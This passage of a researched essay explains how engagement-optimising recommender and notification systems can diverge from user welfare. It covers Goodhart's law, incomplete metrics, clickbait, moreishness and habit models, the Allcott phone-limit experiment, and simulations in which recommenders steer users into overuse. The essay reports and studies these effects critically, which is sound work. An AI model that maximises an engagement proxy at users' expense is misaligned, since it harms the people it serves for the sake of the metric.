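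Newer systems also write the messages. *PushGen* (2025) describes a language model that generates notifications and a reward model that selects among them. The click rate on the replaced messages rose by 14.08 percent, but the number of daily users rose by only 0.067 percent overall and just under 0.2 percent among less active users. Many of the extra clicks probably came from people who would have opened the app that day anyway. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) adds that gains credited to AI-written notifications may come from better targeting or timing. *HGenPush* (2026) describes a video app whose notification system also learns from what people watch after they click.

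### When to stay silent

Instagram has tried to limit unnecessary notifications by estimating how much each one raises the chance that a user will visit. If a daily user has a 95 percent chance of visiting with a notification and 94 percent without, the notification adds one percentage point. For an occasional user with chances of 20 and 12 percent, it adds eight. A system that ranks by predicted clicks may still favour the daily user. Meta (2022) reported that sending notifications based on this estimated increase substantially reduced their number without reducing engagement. *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a later change that penalises notifications that are too similar in content, author or type. This change further cut the number sent each day and raised the click rate.

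LinkedIn treats notifications as a sequence of decisions. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes the best notification available and sends it to the phone's screen, shows it as a mark on the app's icon or withholds it. The reward signals are predicted clicks, actual visits and a penalty for sending too much. A transformer learns from logs which action went with which level of discounted later reward. In use, it predicts the range of rewards realistic for the user, then chooses the action that goes with a selected point in that range. Sessions were 0.72 percent higher than with LinkedIn's earlier reinforcement learning system.

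LinkedIn's penalty discourages excessive notifications, but the rest of its reward signal is engagement. A health app can use a signal that doesn't depend on app use. HeartSteps, a research app that encourages walking, decides up to five times a day whether to send a suggestion. Its reward signal is based on the steps the person takes in the next 30 minutes. Its algorithm also takes into account the burden of recent prompts, which can make later ones less effective.

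Suppose a prompt adds 60 steps now but makes each of the next ten prompts 8 steps less effective. The later loss is 80 steps, so it is better not to send the prompt. An app that counted only whether the person responded to this prompt would still send it. Even the health app's calculation leaves out irritation that doesn't affect walking. To include irritation, the designers would have to ask people how burdensome the prompts are and decide how many steps a reduction in burden is worth.

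Sending too many notifications can reduce use, but the effect can take months to appear. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that quotes the company's data scientists, describes a test in which Facebook sent some users only the few most relevant notifications. Their use of Facebook fell at first, but over the year-long test it gradually recovered and ended up higher than with the usual number of notifications. Their satisfaction rose too. The data scientists thought that people who were interrupted less came to visit more of their own accord.

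With invented numbers, suppose people make four visits a week because of notifications and six without prompting. Cutting notifications lowers prompted visits to one, so the total falls to seven. If unprompted visits then slowly rise to ten, the total after a year is eleven. A two-week test would show a loss of 30 percent, and a year-long test a gain of 10 percent. The quoted account doesn't give the size of Facebook's actual gain, and the result may not hold for apps that people would forget without a reminder. But it does show that a system trained on short logs can miss slow changes in habits. LinkedIn trained its system on one week of data, which can't contain a change that takes months, so the penalty for sending too many notifications has to substitute for measuring that change.

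## What happens when an imperfect metric is maximised

The AI-written notifications in the previous section raised clicks by 14 percent but daily users by less than 0.1 percent. Goodhart's law predicts gaps like this between a metric and its purpose. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, credit the best-known wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is too strong as a general claim, because maximising an imperfect metric can help users a great deal, do nothing for them or harm them, depending on the errors in the metric and on who responds to it.

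Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, illustrated here for a video feed:

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high metric also selects for error | Some of the longest views come from people who fell asleep |
| Extremal | A relationship that holds in the usual range breaks down at the extremes | Thirty minutes of viewing may mean more enjoyment than ten, but six hours may not |
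| Causal | Raising the metric directly doesn't affect what used to make it a good sign | People comment on videos they enjoy, but prompting them to comment doesn't make a video better |
| Adversarial | Other people change their behaviour to raise the metric | Creators write misleading titles |

### Selection with normal errors

The regressional variant is the easiest to calculate. Let the metric be

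*M* = *U* + *ε*,

where *U* is the welfare a user gets from an item and *ε* is everything else that drives use, such as habit or a misleading title. Measure both from their averages, so that an average item has *U* = 0 and *ε* = 0. Now define *b* = Cov(*U*, *M*)/Var(*M*) and split welfare into *bM* and a remainder, *R* = *U* − *bM*. The remainder is uncorrelated with the metric, because Cov(*R*, *M*) = Cov(*U*, *M*) − *b* Var(*M*) = 0. If *U* and *ε* are jointly normal, uncorrelated also means independent, so *R* averages zero at every value of *M*. This gives

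E[*U* | *M* = *m*] = *m* · Cov(*U*, *M*)/Var(*M*).

Suppose *U* and *ε* are independent and each has a variance of 1. The slope is then 1/2. The highest of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of *M* is √2, so the top item has a metric of about 5.4 and an expected welfare of about 2.7. The item with the highest welfare would average 3.85. The metric overstates the welfare of its top item, but choosing by it still captures 71 percent of the possible gain.

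The correlation between metric and welfare drops from 0.71 among all items to about 0.2 among the top one in 10,000. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this pattern benign. The metric becomes nearly useless for telling the top items apart, but stricter selection still raises average welfare.

Now suppose that *ε* has a variance of 4 and a correlation of −0.6 with *U*, because the items that are hardest to stop watching tend to be the less worthwhile ones. The covariance of *U* and *ε* is −0.6 × 1 × 2 = −1.2, so the slope is

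(1 − 1.2)/(1 + 4 − 2.4) = −0.08.

The top item out of 100 has an expected welfare of −0.31, and the top item out of 10,000 has −0.48. Selecting from a larger pool makes users worse off, and picking at random would be better. This can happen only if the errors vary more than welfare does. Majka and El-Mhamdi's guarantee that selection helps therefore requires welfare to have the larger variance.

The slope is constant in both cases, so when the variables are normally distributed, a metric that helps at first never starts to do harm. In the second case the metric was misleading from the start, and a survey of ordinary items could have shown this. Something else must explain a metric that works well in testing but fails when it is heavily optimised.

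### Heavy-tailed errors

Extreme errors may be more common than a normal distribution allows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve, and audience sizes are often heavy-tailed. An item with a metric of 6 could be an excellent item (*U* = 3) with an error of 3, or an average item (*U* = 0) with an error of 6. If *U* and the error are both normal with a variance of 1, the first combination is about 8,000 times as likely as the second. If *U* is still normal but the density of errors is inversely proportional to the fourth power of their size, the second is more than five times as likely as the first.

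Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. If the metric's errors are independent of welfare and have a sufficiently heavier tail than welfare does, the expected welfare of items scoring above a threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises, because the items are selected for large errors rather than high welfare. If instead the tail of the errors is thinner than any exponential and welfare has no upper limit, expected welfare grows without bound.

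In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's version, welfare lies between 0 and 1 and errors follow a power law. As selection becomes stricter, expected welfare rises at first and then falls back to its starting level. They estimate that selecting a smaller share of items than √(1/*ρ*² − 1), where *ρ* is the correlation between metric and welfare among all items, can be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.9 the limit is about half of all items, and for 0.99 it is 14 percent. Safely choosing the top 1 percent would take a correlation of 0.99995. A feed that picks six videos from millions is far more selective than that, although watch time can't have the unlimited tail of a power law because videos end.

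Welfare can fall below average if large errors are also more common among bad items. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, welfare drops towards its minimum as the threshold rises, and with one choice of parameters, each doubling of the threshold cuts welfare to a quarter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a more concrete case where a service chooses among 100,000 recommendation algorithms using a test that underestimates how much people's tastes shift towards what they have watched. Test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction, but the algorithm with the best score achieved a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best algorithm available.

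These are constructed examples, and few studies measure the tails of real errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two models that score chatbot answers and found mostly light-tailed scores. This suggests that the errors were light-tailed too, but doesn't prove it.

### Attributes that the metric omits

Harm can also arise without any random error. In the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, people care about several attributes of the world and the metric counts only some of them. The model makes four assumptions:

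- Welfare rises with every attribute.
- Limited resources, such as attention or screen space, force trade-offs between attributes.
- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The system keeps raising the metric towards its highest possible value.

If the system settles, every attribute the metric omits ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the metric includes.

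Their example is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Welfare is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the feed starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a welfare of 16, and the metric counts only the first two attributes. As the system shifts resources towards them, welfare rises to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5). A company that stopped measuring welfare at that point would conclude that the metric worked. But the metric can still go up, so the system continues to (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where welfare is 14.1.

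According to the main theorem, optimising any incomplete metric eventually pushes welfare below any given level, provided that the minimum value of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds if and only if, for every level of welfare, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. When this condition holds, the usual reason is that each attribute has diminishing returns relative to its cost.

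Without these conditions, the conclusion can fail. If diversity and well-being in the example couldn't fall below 3, the system would stop at (6.4, 6.4, 3, 3) with a welfare of 18.8, and users would be better off than at the start. If people would always accept one unit of revenue for one unit of well-being, and resources placed no limit on the exchange, the system could keep making that trade indefinitely without reducing welfare. If the system had to hold the omitted attributes constant, any gain in a correctly specified metric would be a gain in welfare.

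Designers can also revise the metric as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can guarantee improvement if the metric always counts the attributes that currently matter most, the system wastes no resources, and it changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The theorem has no timescale, so a company can't use it to work out whether it is at the stage where welfare rises or the stage where welfare falls.

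### Rare tastes

Engagement can miss a lot of value even when users choose freely and regret nothing. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a service that shows two items at a time, either of which the user can pick or ignore. Popular items are worth 1 to everyone, apart from random variation. Niche items are worth (1 − *p*)/*p* to a small fraction *p* of users and −1 to the rest. Engagement is the probability that the user picks something.

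When *p* = 0.001, one user in a thousand values niche items at 999. With two popular items on the screen, people pick something 84.5 percent of the time and get an average value of 1.86. Engagement counts a pick once however much the user enjoys it, so showing niche items to those who love them could raise their engagement by at most 15.5 percentage points, or 0.016 points averaged over all users. But it would raise average value by almost 1. To find these people, the system has to show everyone a niche item, and users who dislike it pick something only 75.5 percent of the time. If niche tastes are rare enough, maximising engagement means never searching for the people who have them.

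The alternative policy pairs a popular item with a niche one until the user's choices suggest that they don't especially like the niche. Most users show this on the first screen, so a service that plans ahead loses little engagement. With a discount factor of 0.99, the policy reduces engagement by 0.12 percent and increases welfare by 53.4 percent. For a service that considers only the current screen, it would reduce engagement by 10.6 percent and increase welfare by 29.3 percent.

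The size of the gain depends on the assumption that rarer tastes are more intense. In simulations with less extreme distributions, Besbes and colleagues found the conflict in only part of the range they tried. The asymmetry is more general, because counting picks doesn't measure how much people value them.

### Clickbait and quality

So far the items have been fixed, but creators also respond to the metric. In the model of weights discussed earlier, two creators' tricks cancelled out and users were unaffected. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, assume that tricks make an item worse. In a simple case of their model, a creator chooses a quality *q* and a level of tricks *g*, with

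- user welfare 1 + *q* − *g*
- engagement *q* + *g*
- cost to the creator *q* + *γg*, where *γ* is less than 1.

Users ignore any item that would give them negative welfare. The service recommends the remaining item with the highest engagement, and that item's creator earns 1.

Clickbait tricks raise engagement with less effort than quality does, so creators use tricks first and add quality only to keep users from leaving. An item with no quality can contain up to 1 unit of tricks before users leave, and an item with a quality of 0.5 can contain up to 1.5, so better items contain more clickbait.

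Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in tweets rated by 1,730 people, using the author's apparent anger as a measure of tricks and likes as a measure of quality. The correlation between anger and likes was weak in both feeds ranked for engagement (0.13) and chronological ones (0.09). Likes are also a form of engagement, so the result may only mean that angry tweets attract more likes.

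If tricks take no effort, creators add them until every item gives users zero welfare. If items were recommended at random, creators would make no effort, and users would get a welfare of 1. More generally, when all users are alike and would get some value from an item made without effort, ranking by engagement leaves them worse off than recommending at random.

Making tricks more expensive lowers the quality of what people see. No creator will spend more than the prize of 1, so the highest quality worth producing is (1 − *γ*)/(1 + *γ*). This is 1 when tricks are free but 1/3 when *γ* is 0.5, because creators must also pay for the tricks. Immorlica and colleagues infer that publishing a ranking formula, which makes it cheaper to game, could improve quality. But in this example users gain nothing from the higher quality, because free tricks cancel it out.

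### Popularity and extreme views

*Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) studies a feedback loop that can occur even if creators don't change what they produce. In the model, each news item reports a number that may be close to the truth or far from it, and users have their own estimates of the true value. Users mostly click on items from their own side, and are more likely to click on items near the top. They like or share an item only if it is close to their own view, and people with extreme views like and share more often. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, a like or share adds a further *η*, and popularity determines the ranking.

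In the long run, the clicks on an item are roughly proportional to 1 + *ημ*, where *μ* is its tendency to attract likes and shares. Suppose *μ* is 0.05 for a moderate item and 0.3 for an extreme one. They get equal clicks when *η* = 0, but when *η* = 10 the extreme item gets 4/1.5, or about 2.7, times as many. In Germano and colleagues' simulations, raising *η* from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between what people read and the truth from 2.4 to 3.6. The gap between what the two sides read grew from 1.8 to 2.8, and engagement also rose.

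The model places the truth near the middle of public opinion, so extreme items are inaccurate by construction. If most people were wrong in the same direction, promoting views far from the middle might sometimes help. Germano and colleagues cite Facebook's 2018 change of weights as evidence, because it raised the equivalent of *η*. In Italian and American surveys, people who got political news online became more likely to report extreme positions after the change, compared with those who didn't. The two groups' views could have diverged for other reasons. Three-month randomised experiments on Facebook found no such effect on attitudes. Germano and colleagues attribute this partly to the short period and partly to changing the feed for only a few users.

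### When engagement and quality rise together

Other models of creators' behaviour leave out tricks. In *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026), creators compete only on quality, and a user's welfare equals the quality of the item. The model assumes that only quality drives engagement, so engagement can stand in for welfare. In *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025), creators adapt their work to the service's estimate of what users want, while welfare depends on users' true preferences. Any conflict comes from errors in the estimate, which better prediction can reduce.

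Ranking by engagement can be good for users even when content contains tricks. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases where it produces more welfare than random recommendations. These cases have two types of user, whose tolerance for tricks is similar enough for this result to hold.

In their simple case, extra engagement raises welfare only if more than half of it comes from quality. If a share *s* comes from quality and the rest from tricks, each extra unit of engagement changes welfare by *s* − (1 − *s*). For users who mind tricks only a quarter as much, the share need only be more than a fifth. Once creators in the model are producing quality, they add one unit of tricks with each unit of it, so *s* is exactly half, and welfare stays at zero while engagement and quality rise. Users would keep some of the benefit if they had a better alternative. For example, if another app offered them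 a welfare of 0.5, creators would have to provide at least that much.

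## Why people use more than they want: models of self-control and habit

People often keep using things that leave them worse off, which users in the clickbait model never do. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. In their survey, more than half of participants said they used their smartphones too much, and on average this group wanted to cut their use by about a third. Only 0.5 percent of participants said they used their phones too little.

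Economists explain overuse in two ways. People may act on impulse against their own plans, and they may form habits, so that using an app today makes them want it more tomorrow. A model of a single session shows how much overuse impulse can cause without habit.

### A user in two minds

Kleinberg and colleagues, who told the story of the party guest and the potato chips, treat the user as two decision-makers. System 2 plans ahead and decides whether to open the app. System 1 reacts to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The model has four parameters:

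- Value, *v*, is what an item is worth to system 2, on average, while the user is still interested.
- Span, *q*, is the probability after each item that the user is still interested.
- Moreishness, *p*, is the probability that an item makes the user go on to the next without deciding to.
- The outside option, *W*, is what the user could gain by spending the same time on something else.

While the interest lasts, each item is worth *v* − *W* more than the alternative. There is always a first item, a second with probability *q*, a third with probability *q*² and so on, so the expected number of items is 1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1/(1 − *q*).

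Once the interest has run out, the user leaves as soon as an item fails to appeal to system 1. The probability of at least one unwanted item is *p*, and of at least two is *p*², so the expected number is *p* + *p*² + … = *p*/(1 − *p*). These items are worth nothing to system 2, and each takes up time worth *W*. Adding the two phases gives the expected welfare *S* and session length *T*:

E[*S*] = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

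E[*T*] = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the first expression is negative, the user stays away and both are zero.

Suppose *W* = 1, *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9. The user is interested in 10 items on average and gains 0.5 from each, a total of 5. Every unwanted item then subtracts 1.

| Moreishness *p* | Unwanted items | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
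| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | – | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

If a company made its content steadily more moreish, sessions would lengthen until the user suddenly quit. They would be longest just before that point, when the app is worth nothing to the user. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to heavy users announcing that they are deleting their accounts.

Among many users, departures would be more gradual because people's alternatives differ in value. Someone whose alternatives are worth 1.2 per item would leave once *p* passed 0.71, well before the user in the table. Quitting also depends on how accurately users estimate *p*. If *p* is 0.9 but the user believes it is 0.8, they expect to gain 1 from each visit but lose 4, so they may keep coming back for some time.

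### What session data can't show

Suppose a new ranking formula lengthens the average session from 10 items to 11. The company can't tell from session length alone whether users are better off. Welfare rises from 5 to 5.5 if people are staying interested for longer, with *q* up from 0.9 to 0.909, but falls to 4 if moreishness has instead risen from 0 to 0.5.

Even the full distribution of session lengths isn't enough to determine welfare. A session's length is the sum of two waiting times, one governed by *q* and the other by *p*, so swapping the two values doesn't change the distribution. If *v* is 6, content with *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.5 gives an average session of 11 items and a welfare of 49. Swapping *q* and *p* gives the same distribution but a welfare of 1.

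Recording more clicks and views may not help a company much in learning what users want. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that these signals disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, especially where people make many choices quickly. If so, more data would mainly improve the company's picture of these system 1 reactions.

For some content, engagement is still a good guide. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if no content has a moreishness above *a*, and all values lie within *b* of some *v*<sub>0</sub>, then choosing the content with the longest sessions costs the user at most

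2*b* E[*T*\*] + *a*(*v*<sub>0</sub> + *b*)/(1 − *a*),

where E[*T*\*] is the session length with the content that is best for the user. With *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.01, *v*<sub>0</sub> = 1.5 and sessions of 10 items, the loss is at most 0.37, compared with a welfare of about 5. This is the bowl of salad, which the host can safely refill.

When engagement and welfare favour different content, the more engaging content is either more moreish, or keeps people interested for longer but is worth less per item. The second case can happen without any impulse. After subtracting 1 per clip, a series of 20 tutorial clips worth 1.2 each gives a welfare of 20 × 0.2 = 4, while 10 better clips worth 1.5 each give 10 × 0.5 = 5.

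Moreishness isn't always bad either, since content that is hard to put down is often more enjoyable. Suppose an item's value is 1.5 + *p*, so that value and moreishness rise together. As *p* goes from 0 to 0.68, sessions lengthen from 10 items to 12.2 and welfare rises from 5 to 9.7. Beyond that point, the unwanted items lower welfare by more than the extra enjoyment raises it. By the time sessions have doubled to 24.3 items, welfare has fallen to zero.

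### Finding out how moreish an app is

A service can get some of the missing information by asking people after a session whether it was worth the time. In the model, satisfaction eventually rises with session length if *q* is larger than *p*, because very long sessions then come mostly from lasting interest, and satisfaction eventually falls if *p* is larger. Asking people how long they had meant to stay gives a direct estimate of the number of unwanted items, and how often they choose to come back is another clue.

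Design changes can also reveal moreishness. In the model, a reminder to take a break is an item with no value and no moreishness that doesn't change the user's interest. Suppose every tenth item is a break that takes as long as an ordinary item. With *p* = 0.8 in the original example, the average session shortens from 14 items to 13.7 and welfare rises from 1 to 1.3. With *p* = 0, the breaks only waste time, and welfare drops from 5 to 3.9. If many users leave straight after a break, the content is probably moreish. Autoplay has the opposite effect to breaks, because it removes a moment when the user might have decided to stop.

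A menu forces people to choose, but its previews can also tempt them. If each thumbnail independently has a 20 percent chance of appealing to system 1, at least one of five will do so 67 percent of the time. A longer menu therefore offers system 2 better options but makes it less likely that system 2 will do the choosing. Kleinberg and colleagues find that maximising engagement usually leads to more options than is best for the user, though they also construct a case where it leads to fewer.

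Users can try to correct the system themselves, but they have to make sacrifices to do it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working. System 2 decides whether to start the music, and system 1 determines how long autoplay runs before the listener steps in. Suppose lively music runs for 10 tracks on average and calm music for 4. If the listener accepts every suggestion, the algorithm gets more engagement by suggesting lively music. For calm music to produce more engagement, the listener has to decline lively music more than 60 percent of the time, even on days when they would prefer it to silence.

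### Is system 2 the real user?

Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones, and system 1 as interfering with them. This is a judgement about what counts as welfare, so data on session lengths can't confirm it. The result depends on this judgement. In the row of the table where *p* is 0.8, the four extra items lower the user's welfare by 4 because the model doesn't count any enjoyment of them. If each extra item gave enjoyment worth 0.5, welfare would be 3 instead of 1, and if each gave enjoyment worth 1, there would be no overuse.

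That enjoyment may deserve some weight, because a plan to watch less may come from guilt or from other people's ideas about respectable hobbies, and people can be wrong about what they will enjoy. The model excludes only pleasure that system 2 thinks isn't worth having, and can include pleasure it approves of, as in the example where value rises with moreishness.

People take trouble to enforce their plans, for example by blocking apps on their own phones, which counts in system 2's favour. But setting a limit is also a choice made at a particular moment. A person who sets a strict limit on Sunday may have a good reason to override it on Wednesday, when a friend posts important news. User welfare, in the sense of considered judgement, doesn't always match the earlier plan. Someone who meant to watch for ten minutes and stayed for an hour may be glad of it after thinking it over the next day.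 Researchers would have to ask people both before and after use to find out how often that happens.

### Habit and rational addiction

In the model of a single session, yesterday's use has no effect on today's. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore distinguish moreishness from addiction, in which past consumption changes what a person wants.

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy put past consumption at the centre of their theory of rational addiction, published in 1988. In the theory, a person's enjoyment of a good depends on how much they consume now and on a stock built up by past consumption. Allcott and colleagues write the stock as

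*s<sub>t+1</sub>* = *ρ*(*s<sub>t</sub>* + *x<sub>t</sub>*),

where *x<sub>t</sub>* is consumption in period *t* and *ρ* is the share of the stock that survives into the next period. With *ρ* = 0.3, an hour of use adds 0.3 hours to the next period's stock and 0.09 to the one after. A larger stock makes further use more attractive, which is what makes the good habit-forming.

Becker and Murphy's consumers know all this and choose the plan that is best for them over time. They might knowingly take up a habit-forming good, as a person might start learning the piano because they expect to enjoy it more as they improve. In this theory, heavy use is not evidence of a mistake. The theory can also explain why people give up strong addictions abruptly, because consuming less shrinks the stock, which reduces the desire to consume and so lowers consumption further. An easily tested prediction is that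 people who know the price will rise next month will cut down now, so that they want less when it does.

Early studies looked for foresight among smokers. Frank Chaloupka's *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (1991) used a national health survey of American adults and concluded that smoking is addictive and that smokers give some weight to the future. Allcott and colleagues caution that results like this rule out complete short-sightedness but are consistent with a good deal of it.

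Their own model adds two departures from rational addiction. The first is temptation. In the moment, people act as if each hour of use were worth *γ* dollars more than they would have said in advance. The second is inattention to habit. People choose today's use without fully considering how it will affect what they want tomorrow. Setting both to zero gives Becker and Murphy's theory.

### Paying people to use their phones less

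Allcott and colleagues tested the model on 1,933 American adults with Android phones between March and July 2020. An app called Phone Dashboard recorded the time participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which averaged 153 minutes a day at the start. The researchers call all of this social media use, although browsers accounted for 44 of the 153 minutes.

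A random quarter of the participants got a bonus of $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The researchers announced the bonus three weeks ahead, which let them check for the foresight that rational addiction predicts. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent, while the bonus lasted. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that.

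This persistence is good evidence of habit in a broad sense, but the experiment doesn't show what caused it. People may have felt a weaker automatic urge to check their phones, learned something about how they like to spend their time, or grown less close to their online friends in the meantime.

In the second half of the waiting period before the bonus began, participants' reduction in phone use was only 12 percent of what the model predicts for people who fully consider their future habits. Yet when asked to forecast their use, they correctly expected the bonus to have lasting effects. They understood the habit but did little to act on it, which counts against rational addiction as a description of phone use.

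Separately, 60 percent of participants, chosen at random, could set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. When the time ran out, the app closed. A further random assignment determined whether the user could then extend the limit immediately, after a delay of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all.

Setting a limit was optional, but 89 percent set one tight enough to restrict their usual use, and 78 percent still had one in the last three weeks. Their use was 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, lower than the control group's over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks. Someone whose behaviour always matched their plans would have no reason to pay for a tool that can only restrict them. But 42 percent of participants weren't willing to pay anything.

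People in the control group underestimated their future phone use by 6 minutes a day, or about 4 percent, even though the surveys had just reminded them of their recent use. Underestimation therefore doesn't explain most of the overuse in the experiment.

### From 24 minutes to 31 percent

The figure of 31 percent combines the results of the two treatments. Limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day over the first three weeks. Allcott and colleagues assume that limits remove temptation completely and change nothing else, so they treat the 24.3 minutes as the direct effect of temptation. The bonus of $2.50 an hour cut use by 55.9 minutes a day, which shows how strongly people respond to a price. If use changes in proportion to the price, temptation has the same effect as a subsidy of $2.50 × 24.3/55.9 = $1.09 an hour.

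Habit then amplifies the direct effect. The bonus reduced use by 55.9 minutes while it lasted, and by 19.2 and 12.3 minutes in the two periods afterwards. In the model, the last two numbers depend only on *ρ* and on *λ*, the extra use that each unit of the stock causes. Solving for *ρ* gives

*ρ* = 12.3/19.2 − 19.2/55.9 ≈ 0.30,

and *λ* is then about 1.15. If use stays constant, the stock settles at *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) = 0.43 times that use. Each minute of use therefore leads to another 0.43 × 1.15 = 0.49 minutes through habit, which leads to more in turn. The total is 1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + … = 1.96 minutes. Multiplying 24.3 by 1.96 gives about 48 minutes a day, which is 31 percent of 153.

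So about half of the estimate is a measured effect, and the rest is a prediction about the long run. One of the experiment's results conflicts with that prediction. The model predicts that as people with limits used their phones less, their habits would weaken and the effect of the limits would grow. With the estimated parameters, the effect should have risen from 24 minutes to about 33 in the second three weeks and 41 by the end. Instead, it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost the motivation to keep to their limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices. Until an experiment separates these explanations, 16 percent is the safer figure for what limits achieve, because the 31 percent figure depends on the model.

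The 31 percent estimate could also be too low or too high for other reasons. Many participants could override their limits, so the limits probably left some temptation in place, and most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried gave higher estimates. However, about 12 of the 22 minutes saved went to other apps on the same phone. If people merely swapped Facebook for a game, the limits helped their self-control less than the estimate suggests. The bonus produced no such switching, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

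Some of the extra use may have nothing to do with self-control. *Digital addiction*, a Hamilton Project policy paper by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), describes research by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues on people who would prefer a platform not to exist but stay on it because everyone else does. These people may say they use the app too much and still be making the best choice available to them. A time limit would not help, because it would cut them off from their friends without changing what their friends do.

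The same paper discusses how far the 2020 results generalise. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, and short videos have become much more popular since. Participants had answered advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and their average age was 34. Adjusting the sample to resemble the adult population increases the estimate. The main effects are similar for participants under 30, but the study included nobody under 18. The surveys also guided people through setting limits, whereas most phones leave the feature in a settings menu. An earlier, smaller experiment by Ruru Hoong also found signs of substantial self-control problems with phones.

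### How much harm overuse does

Lack of self-control adds much more use for some people than for others. By the model's estimate, it adds less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

The average loss from overuse is small. The first minute of overuse is worth about as much as the alternative, and the least valuable minute is worth $1.09 an hour less, so the average loss is about 55 cents an hour. Over 24.3 minutes a day, that comes to 22 cents, or $4.62 in three weeks, which is close to the $4.20 that people would give up to keep the limits. Allcott and colleagues put the loss across all American social media users at about $20 billion a year. They also cite estimates that a single platform provides benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year, so people can spend too long on an app and still be much better off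 with it than without it.

The bonus also improved participants' wellbeing slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations on an index of seven questions. Most of the gain came from better concentration and less distraction. Effects on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from chance. Limits had a smaller effect on the index, and that effect could have been due to chance.

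### Simulated users and recommenders

The apps in the experiment stayed fixed, but a real recommender adapts as its users form habits. Two recent papers study this interaction in simulations with no human participants, so their results show only what follows from their assumptions.

Both papers build the user from two learning methods. A model-free part learns the value of each action from past rewards, as in Q-learning, and represents habit. A model-based part plans ahead using a map of what leads to what. The user acts on a weighted average of their estimates,

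*Q* = *βQ*<sub>MB</sub> + (1 − *β*)*Q*<sub>MF</sub>.

Suppose scrolling has a value of 5 under habit and 2 under planning, while a walk has a value of 3 under habit and 6 under planning. If *β*, the weight on planning, is 0.5, scrolling scores 3.5 and the walk 4.5, so the user goes for a walk. If *β* is 0.2, scrolling scores 4.4 and the walk 3.6, so the user scrolls.

In *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025) paired such users with a bandit algorithm that chose among four kinds of content. Brief use was mildly rewarding, while long use led to harmful after-effects. The bandit learned which content the user found most rewarding and steered them towards overuse. Users who relied more on planning were more likely to avoid it. When the researchers left the healthy state out of the users' map of the world, so that they could not plan for it, many more became "addicted",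 even among those who gave planning half the weight.

The paper counts a simulated user as addicted if they don't follow the best possible policy. This is much broader than the ordinary meaning of "addicted", since it includes users who haven't learned the best policy yet.

In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) tried to design a better recommender by pairing two modules. The first earns +1 when the user accepts a recommendation and −1 when they reject it. The second earns +1 when the user avoids content and −1 when use is prolonged. The researchers compared this pair with a system in which both modules are rewarded for engagement, running 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user.

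With the engagement-only system, users for whom most content was addictive mostly overused it, and users for whom most content wasn't addictive gradually left. Few settled into moderate use. Adding the second module made moderate use more common, but over time many users left, which no company would accept. The results were more stable when the engagement module learned slowly, and better still when both modules learned from every interaction. In that version, overuse fell substantially and many users balanced the app with healthier activities.

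The researchers decided in advance which states in the simulation count as prolonged use and how much harm follows, so the second module has information that a real service lacks. On a real app, two hours of viewing might be a lapse for one person and a film that another had planned to watch.

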